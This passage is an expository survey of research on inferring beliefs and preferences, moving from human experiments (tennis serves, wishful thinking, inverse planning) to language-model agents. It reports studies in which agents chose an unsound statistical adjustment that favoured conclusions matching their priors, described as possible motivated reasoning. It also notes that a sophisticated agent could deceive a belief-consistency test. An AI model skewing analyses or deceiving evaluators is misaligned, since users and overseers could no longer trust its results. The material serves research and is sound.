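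One experiment tested CARD on data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly accompanied correct answers in training but was a less reliable sign of correctness in testing. In the least favourable test, CARD scored 63 percent, an ordinary reward model 47 percent, and CRM, an earlier method that also discourages reliance on the phrase, 54 percent. In a similar test with shoe reviews, where positive reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, CARD scored 60 percent, the ordinary model 31 percent, and CRM 34 percent.

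Ng and colleagues also prove a result for cases in which nobody has measured the unwanted attribute. It relies on differences between the people making the comparisons. If each person's judgement depends on every feature that matters, and no irrelevant feature influences everyone, then the features that influence everyone are the ones that matter. Ng and colleagues point out that an irrelevant feature that influenced everyone would be indistinguishable from a real preference. A mistake that everyone makes, such as trusting confident answers too much, would therefore count as something people want.

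CARD comes closest to using independence as the criterion, but it separates features of an answer from a measured attribute. No published experiment appears to separate a planner from a reward function by requiring the two to be independent. A researcher could run one in simulated grids by fixing an agent's reward function, placing the walls at random, and comparing candidate decompositions by the total description length of their parts. If the earlier proofs are a guide, this comparison would reject planners that store routes but would not rule out the negated pair.

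## Measurements of beliefs and preferences in people

Shah and colleagues could check their inferences because they had written their agents' reward functions. Economists cannot directly observe a person's reward function, so they usually assume accurate beliefs, assume known preferences, ask people for their beliefs, or rely on an exclusion restriction.

### Assuming, asking and comparing

Someone who chooses among three actions in each of ten states has a policy described by 20 independent numbers. Their rewards involve 30 unknown numbers, and their beliefs about where each action leads involve another 270. An observer who assumes these beliefs are accurate can estimate the 270 from records of what happened.

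Rawat and Rust point out that some machine-learning methods make this assumption without stating it. "Model-free" methods work directly from recorded sequences of state, action and next state, without estimating the probabilities. This makes sense only if the people in the records expected roughly what happened.

People can also be wrong about what causes what. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) notes that research on belief updating has typically assumed that people know the structure of their environment. It describes a worker who gets a low bonus because the manager is hostile, but blames their own lack of effort and so doesn't look for a better job. An observer who assumed the worker's beliefs were accurate would conclude that the worker likes the job enough to put up with the manager.

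Even with accurate beliefs, the observer has to set some of the rewards in advance. Rawat and Rust find this step credible in a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction one episode at a time. The study sets the reward for quitting to zero, since a reader who quits gets nothing more from the story.

Researchers can check a set of assumptions by predicting behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust cite two studies that fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and then accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. Accurate predictions are good evidence that a model is useful, but weaker evidence that it has the right rewards, because some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data.

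Researchers who ask people for their beliefs often pay them for honest answers. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) used a common scheme. A participant answers a question and states the probability, x, that the answer is right. A computer then draws a random number, z. If z is higher than x, the participant wins a prize with probability z. Otherwise, the participant wins the prize if the answer is right.

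Suppose someone is 70 percent sure. If they claim 90 percent and the computer draws 80, they get a 70 percent chance of the prize when they could have had 80. If they claim 60 and the computer draws 65, they get a 65 percent chance when they could have had 70. So they do best to report 70 percent, however they feel about risk. The reports can still be misleading when the prize is worth more to the person in one state than in another, as it was for the woman in Tsakas's example whose husband was ill.

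Exclusion restrictions are easier to defend when people are randomly chosen to experience the change. Ambuehl and colleagues mention the American draft lottery, which an economist used to measure the effects of military service because it separated serving from the usual reasons for serving, such as social background. A researcher could send a leaflet about a vaccine to people chosen at random. Before reading it, the recipients would, on average, care about their health as much as everyone else. But random choice can't guarantee that the leaflet changes only beliefs. If the leaflet described the disease vividly, readers might also fear the disease more, and the exclusion restriction would fail.

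### What tennis servers believe

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) infers tennis servers' beliefs by assuming that their preference is to win the game. One player serves every point of a game, and the first player with at least four points and a lead of at least two wins it. The server can aim to the receiver's left, right or body. The unknown beliefs are the server's estimates, for each direction, of the chance that the serve lands in and the chance of winning the rally if it does. Both chances can depend on the score and on where the server aimed recently, since players may serve or return better when they repeat a movement.

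A server who always aimed in the best direction would become predictable, so good servers vary the direction of their serves. Game theory predicts that they will vary it until every direction offers the same chance of winning. If servers care only about winning and are still willing to mix directions, an observer can infer that they believe the chances are nearly equal, whether or not they are.

Anderson and colleagues used between 1,050 and 2,372 serves for each of ten pairings of elite players, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. In nine of the ten pairings, they rejected the hypothesis that every serve direction gave the same chance of winning the point. The largest gap in that chance between directions in any situation averaged 27.5 percentage points across the pairings.

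Anderson and colleagues then fitted a single set of chances to both the directions servers chose and the results of the serves. Where the choices and results conflicted, the fitted chances moved away from the actual results until the choices looked sensible. They interpret these distorted chances as the server's beliefs.

They also needed a planner and tried three: one that plans for the whole game, one for the current point and one for the current serve. The table shows the percentage of service games won for four pairings. The last column shows what the server could achieve by choosing the best direction every time, if the receiver didn't adapt.

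| Server and receiver | Actual | Implied by beliefs, if planning the whole game | Implied by beliefs, if planning each point | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2 | 65.0 | 70.6 | 91.6 |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9 | 79.7 | 85.0 | 93.7 |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1 | 58.4 | 71.8 | 86.9 |
| Sampras to Agassi | 88.5 | 75.7 | 86.6 | 94.9 |

The inferred beliefs depend heavily on which planner is assumed. If Andy Murray plans for the whole game, he must be very pessimistic about his own serve. If he plans one point at a time, he has a realistic idea of how often he wins and is wrong mainly about how the serve directions compare. The planners with shorter horizons usually fitted the data best. The single-point planner fitted best in four pairings, the single-serve planner in three and the whole-game planner in only one. In the other two, an unrestricted description of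 the serves fitted better than any planner.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that elite servers lose games mainly because of wrong beliefs rather than bad planning. They calculate that a server with accurate beliefs would do almost as well planning one point ahead as planning the whole game. Nadal, for example, would win 91.6 percent of his service games against Djokovic either way.

Real gains would be smaller because a receiver would eventually notice a fixed pattern, and Anderson and colleagues don't recommend that players adopt one. But less predictable strategies that allowed for errors in the estimated chances also won more games than the players' own strategies.

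The conclusion about beliefs depends on the assumption that servers want only to win the current game. A server with accurate beliefs might choose the same directions to save energy, or to hide a favourite serve until a more important moment. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that players may know things about their own health or stamina that are missing from the records. They answer that their alternative strategies, which use only public information, would still win more often on average. This reply supports their main claim that the players could win more games, but it doesn't show that a player who gives up some of those wins has mistaken beliefs.

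Asking the players is an alternative, but what they say may not match what they do. In an experiment with college players, *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) recorded where each player intended to serve, estimated how widely the serves scattered, and calculated the best target for that player. The stated targets were more aggressive than the best ones, while the actual serves were centred much closer to the best targets. An observer who trusted the statements would infer that these players overrate their accuracy, although their beliefs about it would look nearly right from the serves alone.

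### Does wanting something change what people believe?

A researcher could try to measure preferences by raising the stakes of an event and assuming that people's beliefs about it stay the same. Experiments on wishful thinking test that assumption by keeping the evidence fixed, changing which outcome a participant wants, and measuring whether the participant's beliefs change. In causal inference terms, they test whether beliefs are independent of preferences in influence.

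Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. People at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, tend to be optimistic about their health and reluctant to get tested. Engelmann and colleagues point out that, without a controlled change in people's motives, we can't tell whether wishful thinking causes this optimism.

In the first experiment, 60 participants each completed 216 trials. On each trial, a striped pattern appeared for 150 milliseconds, and the participant had to say whether it tilted left or right. When one of the two tilts appeared, the participant received an electric shock a third of the time, whatever they answered. Each participant had rated the shock between 7 and 9 out of 10 for pain. The experimenters varied which tilt was paired with the shock, so a general tendency to see left or right couldn't explain the results.

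Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones. Someone who got 75 percent of the safe patterns right and 65 percent of the threatening ones would score 10, and someone who always reported the safe pattern would score 100. Participants were significantly less accurate on the threatening patterns. The same happened in three online experiments with 221, 426 and 407 participants, which replaced the shock with a loss of money and used two more visual tasks. The effect was stronger when the patterns were harder to identify.

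Engelmann and colleagues also proposed a model in which people choose their beliefs, trading the comfort of optimism against its costs. It predicts a difference between beliefs on safe and threatening trials of

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how much the person suffers from anxiety, q is the chance of the bad outcome when the threatening pattern appears, and Z is how bad that outcome is. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is for the person to believe something other than what the evidence suggests. λ is higher when the evidence is clearer.

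The experiments supported the model's predictions that W is positive and that clear evidence reduces it, but gave less support to the model's predictions about stakes. In the first three experiments, raising the prize for accuracy 20- to 200-fold didn't reduce wishful thinking. In the second, raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 made participants more anxious but had no significant effect on wishful thinking. Larger prizes reduced wishful thinking only in the fourth experiment, where participants had up to 40 seconds to judge whether an array of 100 dots was mostly red or blue, and only among those who used the chance to look harder. An observer therefore can't correct for wishful thinking just by knowing the stakes.

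A fifth experiment, with 600 participants, compared losses with gains. Participants again showed wishful thinking about losses, but were if anything too pessimistic about gains. This difference may explain the mixed results of earlier laboratory studies, most of which offered gains. Engelmann and colleagues report that one early study's finding of wishful thinking later failed to replicate, another study found it in only one of three tasks, and a third found no tendency to respond more strongly to good news about winning a prize.

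### When the evidence has two explanations

Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, found that standing to gain from an outcome had a small effect on people's beliefs about it, concentrated in a minority of people. Participants saw two carts, each holding an urn X and an urn Y with different mixtures of purple and orange balls. A computer secretly picked a cart and an urn and showed one ball from that urn, and participants stated how likely it was that the ball came from an urn X. In one block of tasks, they earned the same whichever urn the computer had picked, and in the other, they earned more if it was an urn X. The evidence was the same in both blocks, so Qiao could compare each participant's beliefs with and without a reason to hope for X.

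On average, hoping for X raised the stated probability of X by 1.7 percentage points. The effect depended on how people reasoned about the two carts. More than 60 percent of participants mostly behaved like Bayesians, who weigh both carts by how well each explains the ball, and their beliefs moved by only 0.5 points. About 17 percent behaved as if they picked the cart that explained the ball better and ignored the other, and their beliefs moved by 8.4 points.

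A made-up case shows why picking one explanation can magnify a slight bias. Suppose that both urns and both carts are equally likely and the ball is purple. In cart A, 80 percent of the balls in urn X and 20 percent of those in urn Y are purple. In cart B, 30 percent of the balls in urn X and 80 percent of those in urn Y are purple. A purple ball is slightly more likely to come from cart B, where the overall chance of drawing one is 55 percent, compared with 50 percent in cart A. Someone who considers only cart B will think urn X is 27 percent likely, while a Bayesian, who considers both carts, will think it is 52 percent likely.

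Now suppose that hope makes both people treat X as 60 percent likely from the start. Cart A now seems to explain the ball better, by 56 percent to 50. The person who picks one cart switches to A, so their final probability of X rises from 27 to 86 percent, while the Bayesian's rises only from 52 to 62 percent.

Qiao's figures let us estimate how much wishful thinking would distort an inferred preference. Suppose a raffle buyer values a prize at 10 and, without bias, would put the chance of winning at 50 percent. If wanting the prize raises this belief by 1.7 percentage points, the buyer will pay up to 5.17, and an observer who assumes a belief of 50 percent will infer that the prize is worth 10.3 to the buyer. If it raises the belief by 8.4 points, the observer will infer 11.7. Errors of this size would rarely reverse a conclusion about what someone wants. In the jump from 27 to 86 percent,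 however, an observer who assumed the unbiased belief would infer more than three times the prize's actual value to the buyer.

### News about oneself

People also have preferences about what is true of themselves. Many experiments give participants feedback on their intelligence or performance to test whether good news changes their beliefs more than bad news does. Qiao's review describes the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding a stronger response to good news, some a stronger response to bad news, and others no difference. One study found optimism when participants didn't expect to learn the truth soon, but none when they did.

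In one study, where feedback depended jointly on a participant's own work and a teammate's, participants distorted their beliefs about both in ways that protected their view of their own ability. In another study, participants judged identical reports more likely to be independent pieces of information when the reports flattered them, but their final beliefs about their own performance showed no significant bias. This suggests that people can reason in a motivated way without noticeably changing their final beliefs.

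The role of ambiguity is unclear too. Engelmann and colleagues found more wishful thinking when patterns were hard to see. A study in Qiao's review found that good news about oneself had the largest advantage when participants knew exactly how accurate the feedback was, and none when its accuracy was ambiguous. The results are compatible because they involve different kinds of ambiguity, but no single rule yet predicts when preferences will shape beliefs.

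Researchers might be able to measure each person's bias and subtract it. Engelmann and colleagues found that wishful thinking differed between people but was fairly stable for each person across many trials. But they also cite a study of how people updated on news about themselves in three tasks, which found no significant correlation between people's biases in one task and their biases in another. A correction that works for visual patterns may therefore not work for beliefs about one's job prospects.

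All these experiments test whether changing what someone wants changes what they believe. They don't measure whether beliefs and values are correlated across a population for other reasons, such as people learning most about what they already care about. An observer who used Kotlarski's lemma on raffle prices would also need to rule out that kind of correlation.

### How people read one another

People constantly infer what others believe and want, and they usually agree in these inferences. The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues modelled this ability as inverse planning. Their model assumes that a person acts sensibly given their desires and beliefs, and works backwards from the person's actions to infer both. According to Rawat and Rust, later versions allow the person's beliefs to be false.

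In one experiment, participants watched animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spaces for food trucks. A Korean truck is in the space the student can see. The student walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that the student's favourite is a third truck, which sells Mexican food, and that the student had thought it might be behind the building.

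The model gives the same answer. Walking takes effort, so the student must have hoped for something better than Korean food. Turning back shows that the student prefers Korean food to Lebanese, which leaves Mexican as what the student hoped for. Participants' ratings closely matched the model's. A simpler model, in which the student already knows where every truck is, matched them much less well.

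de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, explains the role of prior information with a man called Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Suppose we consider the two desires equally likely and think there is a 5 percent chance that he misread the label. We should then be 95 percent sure that he wants anchovies. If we already know that he hates anchovies, and so give that desire a probability of only 1 percent, we should be 84 percent sure that he took the can by mistake.

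This calculation multiplies the probability of a desire by the probability of a belief, so it assumes that the two are independent before Ben acts. Baker and colleagues' model makes the same assumption. The calculation would change if hoping for tuna made people more likely to see it on a label. If people who want tuna had a 20 percent chance of misreading the label, and the two desires were again equally likely, the probability of a mistake would rise from 5 to 17 percent.

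However, the model's other assumptions, not independence, determine the answer. The model assumes that people pursue what they want, which rules out a student who hates Mexican food and reliably plans badly. It also needs reasonable prior probabilities for each desire and belief, and these determined the answer in Ben's case.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) gives a similar explanation of why reading other people feels easy. Humans have a built-in way of interpreting one another that relies heavily on empathy, projecting their own preferences and beliefs onto the person they are watching. When two observers agree about the student, their judgments therefore aren't independent, and a program without their shared assumptions could reach a different answer.

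### Learning the difference from a few examples

Armstrong considers whether a program could learn these assumptions from a few labelled examples. For instance, programmers might label the anchoring bias as a bias and specify that people are at least weakly rational. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, this gives the program a rough concept of preference. It can then learn much more from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, because it can distinguish passages that are informative about preferences from lies or exaggerations.

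In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a program to separate them using a few labelled examples. The program sorts those examples correctly but makes large errors elsewhere. Giving it the psychology literature doesn't help, because without a good grasp of what a preference is, it treats a paper as one more piece of human behaviour to predict. Armstrong argues that greater intelligence wouldn't solve this, just as it wouldn't help a program classify images if the labels left the categories unclear.

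Anchoring bias is the hard case. It can make people pay more for chocolate after seeing a high number, and Armstrong argues that it has almost the same form as a taste. Hunger also makes people pay more for chocolate, but we count that as part of what they want. A program would have to learn that hunger is a legitimate influence and a random number is not. Examples of hindsight bias, in which people overestimate how predictable an event was, would be little help in learning this because hindsight bias is a mistake about facts.

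It isn't clear which scenario is closer to the truth. The brain often reuses the same machinery for different purposes, which favours the pessimistic scenario. Armstrong's example is that moral feelings about purity draw on disgust. However, people can roughly separate preferences from biases, so some process can do it. A program that could isolate this process in the brain could use it directly, but the process may be as entangled with everything else as preferences are.

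In the comments on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Martin argued that a person has the same preferences and beliefs in both cases but often different biases, so differences between actions and approval would point to bias. For example, people give less weight to the future when they act than when they state their preferences. Martin expected that programmers would still need to label some biases, but perhaps far fewer, and called the size of the reduction an empirical question.

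The comparison would miss any bias that affects actions and approval equally. For example, people who don't notice that a number influenced the price they paid may approve of that price. When actions and approval differ, the comparison also doesn't show which is mistaken. Martin expected approval to be typically less biased than action, or at least differently biased. But the college tennis players' stated targets were further from the best ones than their serves were, so a program that relied on their words over their actions would have corrected them in the wrong direction.

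## Measurements of beliefs and preferences in language-model agents

People remember an experiment, so researchers can't run it on the same person twice under identical conditions. A language model can start fresh each time. Researchers can give it the same case repeatedly, change one sentence of the instructions and compare the results. They can ask for its belief in one run and its decision in another, so that neither answer affects the other. With some models, they can also examine the calculations that produce the answer. But they can't pay a model for honest answers, as experimenters pay people, without first assuming that it wants the payment.

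### Does a model act on its stated belief?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing what a model wants. Suppose a model sees evidence x about a patient. Let θ be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 otherwise. The model forms a belief b, its probability that the patient is ill, and takes an action a. If it weighs the possible results of each action by b, perhaps with some random noise, then the evidence can affect its choice only through b. Write q_a(b) for the probability that it takes action a when its belief is b. Among all the cases with that belief, this probability is the same for patients who are ill and patients who are not:

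Pr(a | b, θ) = q_a(b) = Pr(a | b)

Once we know the belief, the action therefore gives us no further information about the truth. If the model's stated probability is the belief it acts on, the action must also give us no further information about the truth once we know that probability.

Suppose a model states a 50 percent probability of illness for each of 100 patients, but diagnoses 50 of them as ill. If 40 of those 50 are ill, and only 10 of the others are, the model must have based its diagnoses on information about the patients that its stated probabilities don't reflect.

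The derivation allows any preferences about actions and outcomes, provided they do not depend directly on the evidence. Yamin and colleagues point out that without this condition, a reward for whatever the model does would explain all its behaviour without any beliefs about illness. The test therefore excludes the greedy degenerate pair by assumption.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. Each task had 200 cases, which they repeated five times. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

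All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the true diagnosis from the stated probability, then added the action as a second input. On average, adding the action reduced the squared error by 5 to 6 percent for DeepSeek R1 and both versions of GPT-5, and by 15 percent for Llama. The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations. The stated probabilities therefore left out some of the information in the actions, but usually only a small part of it for the stronger models.

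A second test checked whether choices shifted consistently towards some actions and away from others as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations. In six, the data were also compatible with no shift at some levels of probability, and in one, Llama on fever, they did not shift consistently. Because the test accepts a shift in either direction, a model that diagnosed illness mostly in the patients it considered healthiest could pass, and its choices would be interpreted as a preference for wrong diagnoses.

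### What passing and failing can mean

The simplest explanation for a failure is that the model has information it doesn't report. Another is that the stated probability is a noisy reading of a steady belief. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If a model reports 60 percent both when its belief is 50 percent and when it is 70 percent, its actions will help distinguish the two cases.

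The model may also reach different beliefs in different runs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning. A belief from one run may therefore not match an action from another, even if the model always acts on its current belief.

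Preferences can also cause a failure. Suppose a model sincerely believes that age has no effect on a disease, but diagnoses older patients more readily because it considers a missed diagnosis worse for them. If age does raise the risk, the model's diagnoses will predict the truth better than its stated beliefs do, and it will fail. Yamin and colleagues accept that behaviour can't distinguish such a model from one with an unreported belief about age. They make the normative assumption that the extra information in the diagnoses counts as belief.

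Passing is weak evidence as well. A model that reports random numbers and acts at random passes the independence test. So does a model that always reports the exact probability given the evidence, however it acts, because no use of the same evidence could improve on that probability. Yamin and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deceive the tester and pass.

Smolin and Wilder's newer study found smaller violations. It covered nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, playing Werewolf (a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy) and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For the most capable models, the average violation was below 5 percent of the overall frequency of the event. But Smolin and Wilder tested a belief inferred from all 16 of a model's answers to each case, including its decisions.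 This makes the test easier to pass than it would be with a single stated probability, because the decisions helped determine the belief being tested.

### Prior beliefs in data analysis

An agent's beliefs can also affect how it handles evidence. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave agents identical data under different labels. In the medical task, the agents analysed 20,000 artificial patient records and decided whether an exposure, labelled as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "exposure X", caused throat cancer. Another task concerned election fraud in the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country, and a third concerned the chance of a successful attack by China on Taiwan, by Turkey on Cyprus or by one unnamed state on another.

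Yang first measured the prior beliefs of four agents: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent chose the more likely of two claims in 162 comparisons per task. All four considered alcohol the most likely cause of the cancer and vaccination the least likely. The agents then completed 1,800 analyses, five per agent for every combination of three tasks, ten versions of the data and three labels.

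Across the three tasks, the agents' conclusions varied with their prior beliefs. They were most likely to answer yes when the label made that answer plausible to them, and least likely when the label made it implausible. GLM-5.2, for example, concluded that the exposure caused cancer in every run about alcohol and in 12 percent of runs about vaccination, although the data were the same. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception, because its yes-or-no answers changed with the label in the election task but barely changed in the medical and military tasks.

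Yang never varied the agents' goals. No prompt favoured a conclusion, and no agent stood to gain from one, so the experiment can't show whether conclusions also change with goals. Yang instead looked for signs of a goal in how the agents worked. In the medical data, the exposure was harmful, and a sound analysis showed this. An agent could hide the harm by adjusting for medical visits and medication after the exposure, which the exposure could have affected. Yang also built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless but the same adjustment made it look harmful. The table shows how often an agent's last analysis included the unsound adjustment.

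| Agent | Harmful exposure: alcohol / vaccine | Harmless exposure: alcohol / vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26% / 52% | 8% / 4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4% / 10% | 20% / 6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4% / 52% | 22% / 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% / 2% | 2% / 12% |

The first three agents used the adjustment more often when it moved the result towards what they already believed. Claude also ran an average of 4.5 further commands after finding harm from the vaccine, compared with 1.1 after finding harm from alcohol. Yang considers this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, in which an agent protects a conclusion instead of seeking the truth.

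An agent that wanted only the truth might also check surprising results more carefully. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a vaccine causes a cancer, and it uses an analysis that always detects real harm but gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is none. If the analysis shows harm, there is still a 91 percent chance that the result is a false alarm, so it is sensible to look for a mistake. That is a weaker justification for choosing the unsound analysis as the final answer, which Claude did in 66 percent of the runs on the harmful vaccine and 6 percent of those on alcohol. But a strong prior belief could lead an agent to trust whichever method gives the plausible result, even if it has no preference for that result.

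To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to give agents a reason to want one conclusion while keeping the evidence and their prior beliefs the same, as experiments on wishful thinking do with people. The comparisons that measured prior beliefs are similarly ambiguous. A model might choose the claim about alcohol because it considers the claim about vaccines false, or because training has made it avoid endorsing such claims.

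Clearer instructions reduced the effect of prior beliefs. The gap between GLM-5.2's rates of finding harm from alcohol and from the vaccine was initially 88 percentage points. It fell to 72 when Yang told the model to estimate the total effect of the exposure, and to 54 when Yang also made clear that the visits and medication came after the exposure.

### Looking inside a model

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, examined gpt-oss-20b's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid, with the whole grid visible at every step. The researchers recorded 200 attempts, with 3,194 decisions in total.

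They estimated the model's beliefs with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read facts from the activations, such as the model's position and whether it has the key. They also asked the model about these facts directly. To estimate its preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a value g to each state, assuming that the model chooses by the softmax rule among the states one move away. The belief-action gap is then

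max over a′ of E[g(next state after a′)] − E[g(next state after a)]

where a is the action the model took and E is an average weighted by the beliefs from the probes. If the best move has an expected value of 2 and the model chose one with an expected value of 1.5, the gap is 0.5.

The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. On states they had not seen in training, the probes identified the model's position correctly 35 percent of the time before reasoning and 13 percent after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring actions into line with beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

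The estimated preferences are a weak basis for this conclusion. They predicted only 29 percent of new actions before reasoning and 45 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the preferences separately before and after reasoning, each time to the actions whose consistency they wanted to measure. The gap could therefore have shrunk partly because the preferences fitted the later actions better.

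The direct questions gave simpler evidence that the model didn't always use what it could report. In three decisions where it walked into a wall, it correctly answered that its chosen direction was blocked. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. In the part of the data where they had also asked about the grid, its preferred move changed 682 times. At least one of its answers about the current state switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these changes.

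They then intervened on the reasoning. In 396 trials, they gave the model the grid from one decision and part of its reasoning from another. The model assigned an average probability of 60 to 67 percent to the move that belonged with the reasoning, and only 13 to 17 percent to the move that belonged with the grid. When the model's probability for its eventual move was below 70 percent, adding a sentence that called the second-choice move correct switched the choice every time. When that probability was at least 95 percent, the added sentence switched the choice 62.5 percent of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 percent of trials.

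Changing the activations had much less effect. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of trials, no more often than a random pattern of the same size did. Replacing the activations for the last 12 words or word fragments of reasoning with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8 percent of trials. Yet a classifier could predict from the same activations how decisive the model was, so predicting a quantity from a model's activations doesn't show that the model acts on it.

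### Why internal access still needs a rule

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for beliefs that don't show in its actions, and test by intervention whether those beliefs affect its choices. But nothing in the activations is labelled "belief" or "preference". Okcu and colleagues had three candidate measures of the model's belief about a square: a probe before reasoning, a probe after reasoning and a direct question. On the same 15 states, the model's answers to the direct question were always right about whether the square to the left was blocked, while each probe was right 73 percent of the time. Whether the model made a mistake about the wall or ignored what it believed depends on which measure is taken as its belief.

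The estimated preferences similarly depend on which moves are used to fit them. In a separate experiment, Okcu and colleagues fitted values to the same activations twice. Values fitted to the model's own moves predicted 45 percent of those moves, while values fitted to the best possible moves predicted 96 percent of the best moves. An observer could conclude that the model wants to reach the goal but plans badly, or that it wants something else. Values consistent with wanting to reach the goal can be fitted accurately from the activations, but this may only mean that the activations contain enough information about the grid to work out the best route.

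Armstrong's poker program for Alice was easier to interpret because belief and preference had separate lines of code. To find such parts in a network, a researcher needs to specify what they do. One possible rule is that a belief changes with the evidence, and that changing the belief changes the agent's actions in the way that would serve its goals if the new belief were true. A preference would stay the same when the evidence changes and determine which actions a new belief favours. This rule assumes that the agent tends to pursue its goals, so it excludes the negated pair in advance. Okcu and colleagues' interventions don't apply this rule, because the added sentences recommended a move directly and the edits to activations targeted the choice rather than a belief about the grid.

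Smolin and Wilder rely on behaviour rather than internals, and count a quantity as a belief if it predicts many different decisions in a simple way. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that choices can be divided into beliefs, utilities and a tendency to pick the best option, but that other theories of choice divide them differently. Consistent choices alone may not amount to a preference either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes correctly predicted 94 percent of further choices of the same kind, but the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

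### Changing beliefs and goals separately

If beliefs and goals are separate mechanisms, a researcher should be able to change either one without changing the other. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried both kinds of change with the same four models and medical tasks as in the test of stated beliefs. They combined each model's stated probabilities with its choices to infer how much weight it gives to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferred decision. For example, if a model has no option to defer and starts to diagnose illness at a probability of 20 percent, it weighs a missed illness four times as heavily as a false alarm.

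When the researchers told the models what costs to use, stated beliefs changed little in the strongest model and much more in others. The first two columns of numbers below show how much a model's probabilities typically differed when the researchers repeated the ordinary question and when they added costs to it. The last two columns show how often the model's decisions matched the best choice under its stated beliefs and the costs fitted to those decisions, first with the normal prompt and then with one that included the model's own earlier probability.

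| Model | Same question repeated | Costs added | Decisions matched normally | Matched with own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9 points | 11 points | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11 points | 14 points | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 points | 16 points | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 points | 22 points | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The researchers also predicted how much each instruction about costs would improve the decisions if it changed only the costs. These predictions correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56, and at 0.91 when the researchers used the costs the models seemed to have adopted instead of those in the instruction. They take this as support for separating beliefs from preferences, but the second figure is partly circular because they inferred the adopted costs from the same decisions whose improvement they were predicting.

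Changing beliefs gave less clear results. When the prompt supplied the true probability of illness, predictions that held the costs fixed had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. Allowing the costs to change as well raised the correlation to 0.75, but with the same circularity. The models deferred less when given the probability, as if the cost of deferring had risen.

Even a model's own earlier estimate had this effect, although it added almost no information about the patient. The number may have changed the model's planner rather than its preferences. For example, a model might defer by default and calculate only when it sees an explicit probability. Either change would affect the fitted costs in the same way, so the experiment shows that the prompt affected more than belief, but not whether it also affected the planner or the preferences.

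Smolin and Wilder's results are stronger evidence that goals can change without beliefs changing. They asked models to act when a probability was above 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 percent. They also expressed each threshold as how bad one kind of error was relative to the other, and as the odds of a bet. If changing the threshold had greatly changed a model's belief about a case, no single belief could have predicted its decisions at every threshold. For the most capable models, a single belief about each case predicted the decisions accurately, even in a subject area that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting their statistical model. Adding a second hidden quantity to the statistical model didn't improve the predictions. GPT-5.6 Terra also came close to using the thresholds it was given, while weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision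 when it was described in another way.

In capable models, then, instructed goals behave much like a mechanism that a user can change separately from beliefs. There is less evidence that a user can change beliefs separately from goals, since supplying a belief also changed how models decided. The user supplied these goals, as in the theorem about agents that accept many goals, and they may be easier to separate from beliefs than preferences a model acquired in training. Training shapes a model's beliefs and preferences together, so the two could share information even if an instruction can change one alone. None of these studies measured such shared information. A more direct test would train copies of one model to prefer different outcomes and check whether their beliefs about those outcomes diverged. It would then teach the copies new facts and check whether their preferences stayed the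 same.
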